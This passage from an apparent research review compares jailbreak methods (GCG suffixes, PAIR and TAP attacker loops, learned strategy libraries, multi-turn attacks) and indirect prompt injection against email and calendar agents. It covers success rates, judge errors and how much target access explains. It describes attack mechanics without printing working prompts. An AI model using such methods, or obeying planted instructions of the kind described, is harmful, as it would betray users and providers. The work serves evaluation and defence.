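Prices and hardware change, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they require. Their formulas for one step are

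$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

where $N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the numbers of parameters in the target, the judge and the attacker model. The lengths, in tokens, are those of the target's reply ($L_{\text{gen}}$), the judge's input ($L_J$), the attacker model's text ($L_A$) and the request with its suffix ($L_{\text{opt}}$). The 128 stands for the candidates that GCG tests in this set-up, and the 3 covers the gradient.

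For a target with 7 billion parameters and typical lengths, testing the candidates and computing the gradient takes about 180 trillion operations per step, while generating one reply takes about 3.5 trillion. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens, which takes about 32 trillion operations. In PAIR, judging therefore takes about nine times as much compute as generating the target's reply.

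On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR needed an average of 39 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, and GCG needed 400 trillion. On the 0.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were much closer, at 15.5 and 20 trillion. GCG's extra computation grows with the size of the target, while the computation for PAIR's attacker model and judge stays roughly the same. These results are weak evidence about difficult requests, because Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed only ten steps, in which GCG tests 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of its default number. Reaching 50% took the equivalent of about two GCG steps, which suggests that many of the requests needed little optimisation.

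PAIR takes less compute than GCG, but it is not always more effective. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) reports tests of both methods run directly against three small open models, with a recent 12-billion-parameter model from Google writing PAIR's prompts. GCG did better on Vicuna (54% against 17%) and Mistral (46% against 31%), while PAIR did better on Zephyr (60% against 53%). Many of PAIR's prompts stayed so close to the original request that the target refused them.

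Menon and Cheng were mainly interested in exposure, since every call to a deployed model gives its provider a chance to detect the attack. They therefore reduced the score of a successful attack according to the number of extra calls it made. For PAIR, the reduction was exactly a fifth on all three models, because they ran all 20 rounds every time. The published algorithm stops at the first success, so their figures do not show how quickly PAIR succeeds.

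GCG's steps expose the attacker to detection only if someone is monitoring the model under attack, and nobody monitors a copy that the attacker has downloaded. When PAIR and TAP attack an API-only model directly, they need far less computation than GCG but leave much more evidence in the provider's logs.

### How later methods change the loop

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each new request, but several successors keep a record of what worked before. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a model that compares pairs of earlier attempts and describes what the higher-scoring prompt did differently. The software stores that description with the reply to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the attacker model receives the description as a suggestion. The attacker can therefore reuse an approach that overcame a similar refusal to a different request.

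*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reduces the attacker model's role further. It selects from a tree of 164 prepared strategies and increasingly favours those that scored well on earlier requests. Templates and fixed rules produce most of the text, and the attacker model is used mainly when the search stalls. With at most ten queries per request, TRAP had a higher success rate than PAIR and TAP on six of seven newer models, but all three methods failed completely on GPT-OSS-120B.

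That comparison cannot show how much the learning contributes, because TRAP starts with a store of prompts that had already worked for other methods, and the methods had unequal query budgets. The internal tests are more informative, though they used only 52 requests. Removing these prompts cut success on GPT-4o mini from 62% to 23% but slightly raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replacing the tree with a flat list of the same 36 strategies usually made only a small difference.

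Other researchers have changed how the attacker model chooses its next prompt. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) lists methods that add more reasoning between attempts and methods that train the attacker model for the task. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to choose which kind of change to make to a prompt. The system's reward depends partly on whether the reply contains common refusal phrases. Training does some of the search work before the first query on a new request.

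PAIR sends the target each prompt in a fresh chat, whereas multi-turn attacks continue the same conversation. *One Word at a Time* (2026) describes Chain of Attack, which leads the target towards the forbidden request over several messages and adapts each message to the previous reply. The target then responds to its own earlier answers as well as the attacker's messages. A filter that checks each message separately may miss such an attack because the intent can be spread across the conversation.

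## How large is the gap on GPT, Claude and Gemini models?

On the GPT-4 models of 2023 and 2024, PAIR and TAP succeeded on 33% to 94% of requests, depending on the study, while transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 0% to 47%. The studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so attacks are best compared within the same study. Whenever researchers ran both kinds of attack on the same version of GPT-4, PAIR and TAP did better. The results for GPT-3.5 and the early Claude models are less consistent. In GPT-5 tests published in 2026, transferred GCG suffixes almost never worked and TAP seldom did.

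### The first transfer results

Zou and colleagues published the first large test in July 2023. They added their universal suffixes to 388 requests and sent them to five API-only models: GPT-3.5 (version 0301, dated 1 March), GPT-4 (version 0314, dated 14 March), Claude Instant 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, Google's predecessor to Gemini. They counted any reasonable attempt at the task as a success, as in their tests on open models.

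| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| A suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
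| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of these four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

GCG's highest figures are in the bottom row, but each request there had four chances to succeed, and PaLM 2 also wrote eight replies to every prompt. The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, about 26 percentage points more than the 8% it complied with without any attack. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, both higher than in its table.

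Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and asked for clarification. On Claude 2, even with four attempts, only about eight of 388 requests succeeded.

An early informal test suggested that wording also mattered. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of the prompt for each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of those requests then succeeded.

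### PAIR and TAP on the same models

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as the judge. In the July 2024 revision of their paper, PAIR succeeded on 51% of requests to GPT-3.5 (version 1106), 48% to GPT-4 (version 0125-preview) and 73% to Gemini Pro. Successful attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro took about 24 queries on average. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% to Claude 2.1.

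On the same five models, GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5, 4% on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and never on the two Claude models. This comparison favours GCG because it excludes suffixes that failed on Vicuna. Even so, PAIR led by 44 percentage points on GPT-4 and 69 on Gemini Pro.

Readability alone does not explain PAIR's results. Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. On average, the templates worked on 3% of requests to GPT-4, about the same as GCG, and on 17% of requests to Gemini Pro.

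Mehrotra and colleagues found the largest gap. They tested 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their targets included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024. GCG's suffixes were again optimised on Vicuna.

| Target | GCG, transferred | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 8% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 0% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0% | 78% | 94% |
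| PaLM 2 | 16% | 86% | 98% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 24% | 60% |

With only 50 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but even 6% would barely change the comparison. A more serious concern is that GPT-4 both guided TAP's search and graded the results, which could inflate TAP's measured success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and found a similar pattern. The pattern also held on 123 new requests, which they generated only after finishing their experiments on the first set, so they could not have tuned TAP to them.

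Claude 3 Opus was the hardest of these targets. TAP averaged 116 queries per request on it, compared with 12 to 29 on the others.

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why GCG transfers poorly. Developers may have updated their models to resist it, and meaningless strings may transfer less well than natural language. The first reason is doubtful for GPT-4 0613, which dates from June 2023, about six weeks before Zou and colleagues published GCG. However, they had shown OpenAI preliminary results before publication.

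### How often does simply asking work?

An attack's success rate can be misleading if the model would have answered some of the requests anyway. The widest comparison of the period, an early 2024 benchmark of 33 models and 18 attack methods, recorded how often each model complied when asked directly. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for the purpose judged most of the replies to its roughly 400 text requests, while a separate program checked for copyrighted text. To save money, the researchers replaced proprietary models, such as the GPT-4 evaluator that normally guides TAP, with the open model Mixtral. They acknowledged that this could make the attacks less effective.

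| Target | Asked directly | GCG, transferred | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 21% | 38.9% | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 33% | 42.5% | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 21% | 22.0% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 9% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Claude 1 | 5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude 2 | 2% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
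| Gemini Pro | 18% | 18.0% | 35.1% | 38.8% |

On GPT-4 0613 and Gemini Pro, adding a GCG suffix worked hardly better than asking directly, whereas PAIR and TAP roughly doubled the success rate. On GPT-4 Turbo, however, the suffixes raised the rate from 9% to 22%.

The direct rates are high partly because the benchmark includes requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with background text. Without those two groups, GPT-4 0613 complied with 10% of direct requests. GCG raised that to 14.0%, PAIR to 38.5% and TAP to 43.7%. GCG therefore added about four points and TAP about 34.

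Mehrotra and colleagues had tested the same version of GPT-4 and got 0% for GCG and 90% for TAP. The gap is only 21 points on the full benchmark, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The two tests used different requests, judges, evaluators and suffixes, any of which could have contributed to the difference.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer check on the effect of the judge. It used the same 100 requests, the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the same settings for PAIR as the PAIR paper, but with Llama-3-70B as the judge. On GPT-4, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR on 34%. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 2% to 10% for GCG and 25% to 44% for PAIR, so chance in the choice of requests cannot explain the difference. The gap on GPT-4 was also large in the PAIR paper, where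 Llama Guard was the judge and the rates were 4% for GCG and 48% for PAIR.

### Where the gap closes or reverses

On GPT-3.5, the two papers' results differ on which attack is better. With Llama Guard as the judge, transferred GCG beat PAIR by 57% to 51%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, PAIR beat GCG by 71% to 47%. Results in the 33-model benchmark also vary by GPT-3.5 version, with PAIR and TAP doing better than GCG on 0613 but worse on 1106. The later version complied with a third of requests when asked directly, so none of the three attacks had much effect on it, and PAIR added only two points.

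GCG also beat TAP on Claude 1 in that benchmark, by 12.1% to 7.0%. Its smaller lead over PAIR depends on the copyright and background-text requests. Without them, PAIR reached 13.0%, GCG 11.0% and TAP 7.0%. GCG's success on early Claude models varied greatly with the suffix and the model version. Zou and colleagues reached 37.6% on Claude Instant 1 with the suffix made partly on Guanaco, but 2.6% with those made on Vicuna alone. The Vicuna suffixes in the PAIR paper never worked on Claude Instant 1.2.

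On Claude 2 and 2.1, both kinds of attack nearly always failed. No study found a success rate above 5%, and the benchmark's direct requests succeeded about 2% of the time, so these results can't show which attack is stronger. The benchmark's researchers also could not switch off the filters in the Claude and Gemini APIs, so some attacks may have been blocked by a filter rather than by the model's training. The gap reappeared in the next generation, when Mehrotra and colleagues got a 60% success rate with TAP on Claude 3 Opus and no successes in 50 tries with GCG.

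The clearest reversal is on open models, where GCG does not have to transfer. Mehrotra and colleagues list success rates of 54% for GCG and 4% for TAP on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They ran TAP themselves but copied GCG's figure from an earlier version of the PAIR paper, whose July 2024 revision gives GCG only 2% on the same model. JailbreakBench reports 3% for GCG and 0% for PAIR. In the PAIR revision and JailbreakBench, both attacks nearly always failed on Llama 2, so neither source shows a clear lead for GCG.

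The 33-model benchmark supports the reversal, though with a smaller margin. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, while PAIR and TAP each succeeded on 9.3%. GCG also led by at least 15 percentage points on the two larger Llama 2 models. It beat TAP on 14 of the 19 open models it was run on directly, and one of the other five had been trained specifically to resist GCG. With access to the weights, GCG was usually the better attack on the open models of that time, so its poor results on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro do not reflect a general weakness in its search.

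### GCG and TAP against agents in 2026

Hofer and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested both methods on much newer models. They measured indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, so an agent can fail the test without producing any forbidden content.

The experiments used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles email and calendars, bank accounts, travel bookings or workplace messages. In one test, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The agent looks up the calendar entry, which contains a planted instruction to send a friendly email to a stranger. After the run, a program checks whether the agent sent the email, which avoids the uncertainty of asking a language model to judge the outcome.

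Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four planted tasks from each of the four domains and combined them into 20 pairs per domain, or 80 in all. They ran each attack in two forms. The single-task form produces text for one known pair, while the universal form produces text that should work whatever the user has asked for. They optimised the universal form on 18 pairs from three domains and kept the travel domain for testing.

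GCG optimised 30 tokens, with 15 placed before the planted instruction and 15 after it, since this worked better than putting all 30 on one side. Its target output was a sentence in which the agent agrees to the planted task, such as "I will delete all files in the directory". Each single-task run took 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 evaluations, which is close to GCG's usual budget.

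For TAP, GPT-5 wrote the injections and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored the agent's responses. GPT-5 received the score, the agent's full reply and a record of any tools the agent had tried to use. The search started from three prompts, wrote three revisions of each, kept at most eight and went five levels deep. Hofer and colleagues left out TAP's usual topic check because it did not help with injections.

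Each optimisation was repeated four times from different random starting points, and every resulting injection was tested six times. The success rates below count all of these trials.

| Target | Attack | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GCG, direct | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, written by GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | TAP, written by GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
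| GPT-5 | GCG, transferred | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, written by GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | TAP, written by GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

TAP did better than GCG on GPT-5, but it still failed in more than 95% of trials. Success rates would be higher under the rule most jailbreak studies use, which counts an attack as successful if it works once during the search. Universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task TAP on about 14%. All of Universal TAP's successes on GPT-5 came from the three domains on which it had been optimised, and it never worked in the travel domain.

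TAP's lead over GCG depends on which model writes the injections. When GPT-5-mini wrote the universal injections, TAP's success rate fell to 0.4% on GPT-5 and to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, where it was less than half of GCG's rate. In TAP's best runs, GPT-5 was also both the attacker and the target. Hofer and colleagues did not test an equally capable attacker from another developer, so we cannot tell from their results whether using the same model for both roles helped.

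On the open model Qwen3-4B, TAP outperformed GCG when GPT-5 wrote the injections, even though GCG had full access to the weights. In the email and calendar tasks, however, universal GCG did at least as well as TAP. GCG had also beaten TAP on most open models in the 2024 benchmark. Hofer and colleagues think GCG's search is unstable in this setting. In a separate test on the email and messaging domains, they replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token swaps and kept everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradient gave GCG no visible advantage.

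Hofer and colleagues report figures for Claude and Gemini only for transferred GCG. They took 20 task pairs for which GCG had found working injections on Qwen3-4B and tried those injections on other models. On Qwen3-4B itself, the single-task injections succeeded in 61.3% of trials and the universal ones in 47.5%. Both kinds succeeded in under 2% of trials on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single-task injections succeeded in 1.9% and the universal ones in 7.7%.

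The study used pairs on which GCG had already succeeded, which should have favoured transfer, so the low figures are more convincing. However, all the injections came from one small model, whereas Zou and colleagues had optimised their suffixes on two or four models together. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that using several source models might improve transfer. They did not run TAP on Claude or Gemini, so the study does not measure the gap on those models.

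### The newest models

More recent benchmarks do little to extend the comparison to current proprietary models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems and no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the researchers keep the exact set of attacks secret to limit misuse, so readers cannot use these figures to compare GCG with PAIR or TAP. Xu and colleagues included proprietary models in their benchmark of 13 attacks, but the newest from Anthropic and Google were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2025.

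None of these studies tests the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families. GPT-5 is the newest proprietary model on which any of them compares transferred GCG with TAP, and that comparison is about prompt injection.

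## Could the gap come from how success is measured?

Measurement problems explain much of the disagreement about the size of the gap, but they don't account for all of the gap on GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. Some of these problems favour GCG, others favour PAIR and TAP, and several make real differences between attacks look smaller than they are.

### Judges

The simplest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts any reply without one as a success. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested this string-matching judge and five language models against human labels. They used 200 jailbreak prompts with their replies, plus 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the replies and agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

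| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed | How a true gap of 30 points would appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 8 points |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 9 points |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 18 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 23 points |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 24 points |
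| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 25 points |

The last column follows from a formula in the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

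For two attacks with true success rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the expected measured gap is therefore $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)$. A judge with the same error rates on both attacks shrinks the expected gap but cannot create one.

A judge can create a gap only if its errors depend on the attack, and string matching probably errs in GCG's favour. GCG optimises for an agreeing opening, and string matching counts a reply with that opening as a success even if it then changes subject. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that meaningless suffixes also mislead better judges, because a confused model may produce a reply that looks compliant but contains nothing harmful.

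PAIR and TAP benefit from a different error. Their search ends when the judge wrongly marks a response as a successful attack, and if the same judge also scores the final result, that error counts as a success. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) criticise the PAIR and TAP papers in *HarmBench* for scoring attacks this way.

Automated judges seldom score plain refusals as jailbreaks. PAIR sent about 9,000 prompts to Claude 2.1 without a recorded success. Partial or evasive answers are more likely to be scored wrongly, and GPT-4 gives more of them. Mehrotra and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge scored 13% of failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed no real ones. By that judge's scores, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 percentage points higher than PAIR's, but the difference was 18 points when the researchers labelled the replies by hand.

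The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Judging remains difficult in 2026. The automated judge in the MLCommons benchmark flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, which tends to produce more false alarms. They also failed to reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. It can mean that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt, or that its reply achieved the harmful aim.

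### Reply length and choice of requests

Researchers usually stop the target's reply after a fixed number of tokens. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this limit could alter the success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a string matcher. Longer replies score lower, perhaps because the model has more room to add a refusal phrase. A short limit should therefore help GCG most, since its loss covers only the opening of the reply, although nobody in these studies tested this directly. JailbreakBench and the TAP paper used a limit of 150 tokens, while HarmBench used 512. This difference makes their absolute figures hard to compare, but each study applied the same limit to every attack.

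Duplicate requests also inflate GCG's measured success, particularly with a universal suffix. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct requests among the 500 harmful behaviours in AdvBench. A "held-out" request may therefore be a rewording of one that the search has already used, which makes a suffix look more general than it is.

Duplicates also make results look more precise than they are. Zou and colleagues' best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of 388 requests to GPT-4. With 388 independent requests, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. If the set were equivalent to only 58 independent requests, the margin would be about 12 points.

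Some test sets include harmless requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Without any attack, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the set. Harmless requests raise every attack's score and leave less room for the scores to differ.

JailbreakBench avoids many of these problems by using 100 distinct requests, 55 of them new. GCG scored lower on it than in earlier work, which Chao and colleagues attribute mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

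### One try or ninety

Attacks also differ in how many tries they get per request. If each try has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The success rate over ten tries is therefore about 65%, even though no individual prompt has improved.

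The formula overstates the gain when some requests are much easier than others. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the average chance per try is still 10%, but ten tries also succeed on only 10% of requests. Real results usually lie between this case and the formula's prediction.

Zou and colleagues' combined figure of 46.9% for GPT-4 counts a request as a success if any of several prompts worked. Three of those prompts had individual rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes had been independent, the combined rate would have been about 65% or higher, so the prompts largely succeeded on the same requests. The extra tries still added 12 points to the rate of the best single suffix, so comparing the combined figure with an attack that had one try would overstate GCG's relative success.

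PAIR gets many more tries, up to 90 per request. If every query had the same independent chance of success, a 0.7% chance would be enough to produce PAIR's 48% on GPT-4. PAIR's queries are neither independent nor equally good, because it revises its prompts, but the calculation shows how low the success rate per query can be. In the same paper, each request to GPT-4 received one transferred GCG suffix, and 4% succeeded. Ninety different suffixes with independent 4% chances would succeed on 97% of requests. That figure is unrealistic because the successes of different suffixes overlapped in Zou and colleagues' results, but a fair test would still have to send GPT-4 many different suffixes per request. Resending the same one would add little, since the researchers set the target models to give nearly the same reply each time.

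Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which GCG scored lower because it had fewer attempts. On Llama 2 13B, GCG scored 31% and a rival method scored 89%. The rival sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, so it had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

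One study tested how often plain requests succeed through repetition, without any jailbreak. It sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that made the replies highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same 160 requests scored 88%, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were mild, so the result may not hold for more harmful ones. Still, it suggests that a method allowed 90 queries should have to beat sending the plain request 90 times. The GPT-4 studies don't make that comparison.

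The TAP paper gave transferred attacks an advantage in one respect. Because GPT-4's verdicts varied between runs, Mehrotra and colleagues asked for ten verdicts on each transferred prompt and counted a success if any was positive. GCG still scored zero on the GPT-4 models and Claude 3 Opus.

### Models that change between studies

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in its own paper and 60% in the TAP paper. The two papers tested different versions of GPT-4, with different requests, judges and attacker models. With samples of only 100 and 50 requests, chance alone could also produce a 12-point difference. In the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues mention randomness in the attacker model and changes to the target or the evaluator when discussing why their PAIR results differ from those published earlier.

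They also suspect that OpenAI's updates reduced GCG's transfer rate. Researchers often cannot check such explanations because providers retire old versions. Zou and colleagues got their best results on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mazeika and colleagues left those versions out because OpenAI did not guarantee access to them after June 2024. Any difference between GCG's 2023 figures and later PAIR figures may therefore reflect the model version as well as the attack.

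Updates are a particular problem for attacks that are already public. In JailbreakBench, a popular human-written template succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to the GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it. A developer could also train a model to resist a published GCG suffix. A study that reuses suffixes from the 2023 paper may therefore measure the developer's fixes and understate what a new GCG run could achieve. PAIR and TAP avoid this problem because they write new prompts for every test.

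Both benchmarks avoided the problem by optimising new suffixes. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request on Vicuna alone. Mazeika and colleagues optimised theirs over many requests and four open models, two Vicuna and two Llama 2, which is closer to Zou and colleagues' method for transfer.

Researchers could not switch off the filters in the Claude and Gemini APIs, which adds another uncertainty. These filters would widen the gap if they reacted to strange text, but could block either kind of attack if they reacted to harmful answers. As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, the OpenAI API had no such filters, so the results on GPT models are easier to interpret.

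### What remains under one protocol

The most reliable comparisons use the same requests, judge, reply length and model version for every attack. HarmBench meets these conditions. Each method first produces its finished prompts, the target model then answers them, and a classifier that played no part in the search judges the replies. A reply wrongly judged a success during PAIR's search therefore does not automatically count as one in the final score.

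On HarmBench's 200 self-contained requests, GCG succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 21.0% of the time, compared with 39.0% for PAIR and 41.7% for TAP. Against Gemini Pro, the rates were 15.6%, 35.6% and 39.0%. Across these two models and GPT-4 0613, PAIR led GCG by 18 to 25 percentage points and TAP led it by 21 to 30. The true leads may be larger, because Mazeika and colleagues guided PAIR and TAP with a cheaper evaluator than usual.

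The gap does not appear on GPT-3.5 Turbo or the Claude models, which was also true on the full benchmark. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GCG led by 9 to 15 points.

JailbreakBench gives a similar result on a later version of GPT-4, where PAIR scored 34% and GCG 4%. For judge error to explain all of this gap, Llama-3-70B would have had to accept about a third of PAIR's failures but only 4% of GCG's. In its test against the experts, it wrongly accepted 11.6% of harmless replies. If that rate applied to PAIR's failures, PAIR's true success rate would be about 27%. Even if all of GCG's recorded successes were real, its rate would be only about 4%, leaving a gap of about 23 points.

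Both benchmarks still let PAIR and TAP query the target during the search, which transferred GCG could not do. Part of the remaining 20 to 30 points could therefore come from this access to the target rather than from the kind of text each attack produces.

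## How much of the gap comes from access to the target, and how much from the kind of text?

On most of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2023 and 2024, access to the target explains more of the gap than the kind of text does, though the split varies a great deal between models. The most direct way to separate the two causes is to develop GCG suffixes and PAIR or TAP prompts on the same source model, then send both, unchanged, to a target that neither search has queried. Feedback from the target then can't explain any difference in success.

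### Transferred prompts and transferred suffixes

Mehrotra and colleagues made this comparison with 50 AdvBench requests and Vicuna as the source model. On Vicuna, TAP found a working prompt for 49 of the requests, PAIR for 47 and GCG for all 50. The table shows how many of these prompts also worked for the same request on each new target. The last column repeats TAP's success rate when it queried the target directly.

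| Target | GCG, transferred | PAIR, transferred | TAP, transferred | TAP, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 4 of 50 | 8 of 47 | 11 of 49 | 76% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 0 of 50 | 8 of 47 | 7 of 49 | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 0 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 | 84% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0 of 50 | 10 of 47 | 20 of 49 | 94% |
| PaLM 2 | 8 of 50 | 7 of 47 | 12 of 49 | 98% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 2 of 50 | 16 of 47 | 27 of 49 | 96% |
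| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 50 | 2 of 47 | 4 of 49 | 60% |

TAP's prompts transferred to each of the seven targets more often than GCG's suffixes did. On GPT-4, only seven attacks succeeded, and all were TAP's. If both kinds of attack were equally likely to transfer, the chance of that would be about 0.6%. On Claude 3 Opus, all four successes were TAP's, but the equivalent chance is about 6%, so this is weak evidence that TAP transfers better. PAIR's prompts also transferred more often than GCG's suffixes to most targets, but not to PaLM 2.

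Chao and colleagues ran a similar test with the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on a later version of GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes on each model. Almost nothing transferred to the two Claude models. On GPT-3.5, GCG's suffixes transferred slightly more often than PAIR's prompts (57% versus 52%).

GCG leads on GPT-3.5 only because the percentages leave out requests on which the attack had already failed on Vicuna. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests on Vicuna, and PAIR on 88%. Out of all 100 requests, GCG's suffixes therefore worked on GPT-3.5 for about 32, and PAIR's prompts for about 46.

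### Splitting the gap by subtraction

TAP's direct rates cover all 50 requests, so its transferred successes should also be counted out of 50. On GPT-4, GCG's transferred suffixes worked on 0% of requests, TAP's transferred prompts on 14%, and direct TAP on 90%. Switching from GCG's suffixes to TAP's prompts, with both still transferred, therefore adds 14 percentage points, and letting TAP query GPT-4 adds the other 76. On GPT-4o, the same two changes add 40 and 54 points respectively.

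| Target | Total gap between GCG and direct TAP | Added by the kind of text | Added by access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 68 points | 14 | 54 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 90 points | 14 | 76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106) | 84 points | 32 | 52 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 94 points | 40 | 54 |
| PaLM 2 | 82 points | 8 | 74 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 92 points | 50 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60 points | 8 | 52 |

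Gemini Pro is the only target on which the kind of text adds more than access does. In the PAIR paper, however, access adds more on a model of the same name. After the same correction for failures on Vicuna, the text adds about 20 points on Gemini Pro and access adds about 51. On GPT-4, the text adds about 22 points and access about 24.

These figures also depend on the order of subtraction. Let $T$ stand for the success rate of a transfer attack and $D$ for that of a direct attack, with a label for token-level or prompt-level text. There are two ways to break up the same gap:

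$$D_{\text{prompt}} - T_{\text{token}} = (T_{\text{prompt}} - T_{\text{token}}) + (D_{\text{prompt}} - T_{\text{prompt}})$$

$$D_{\text{prompt}} - T_{\text{token}} = (D_{\text{prompt}} - D_{\text{token}}) + (D_{\text{token}} - T_{\text{token}})$$

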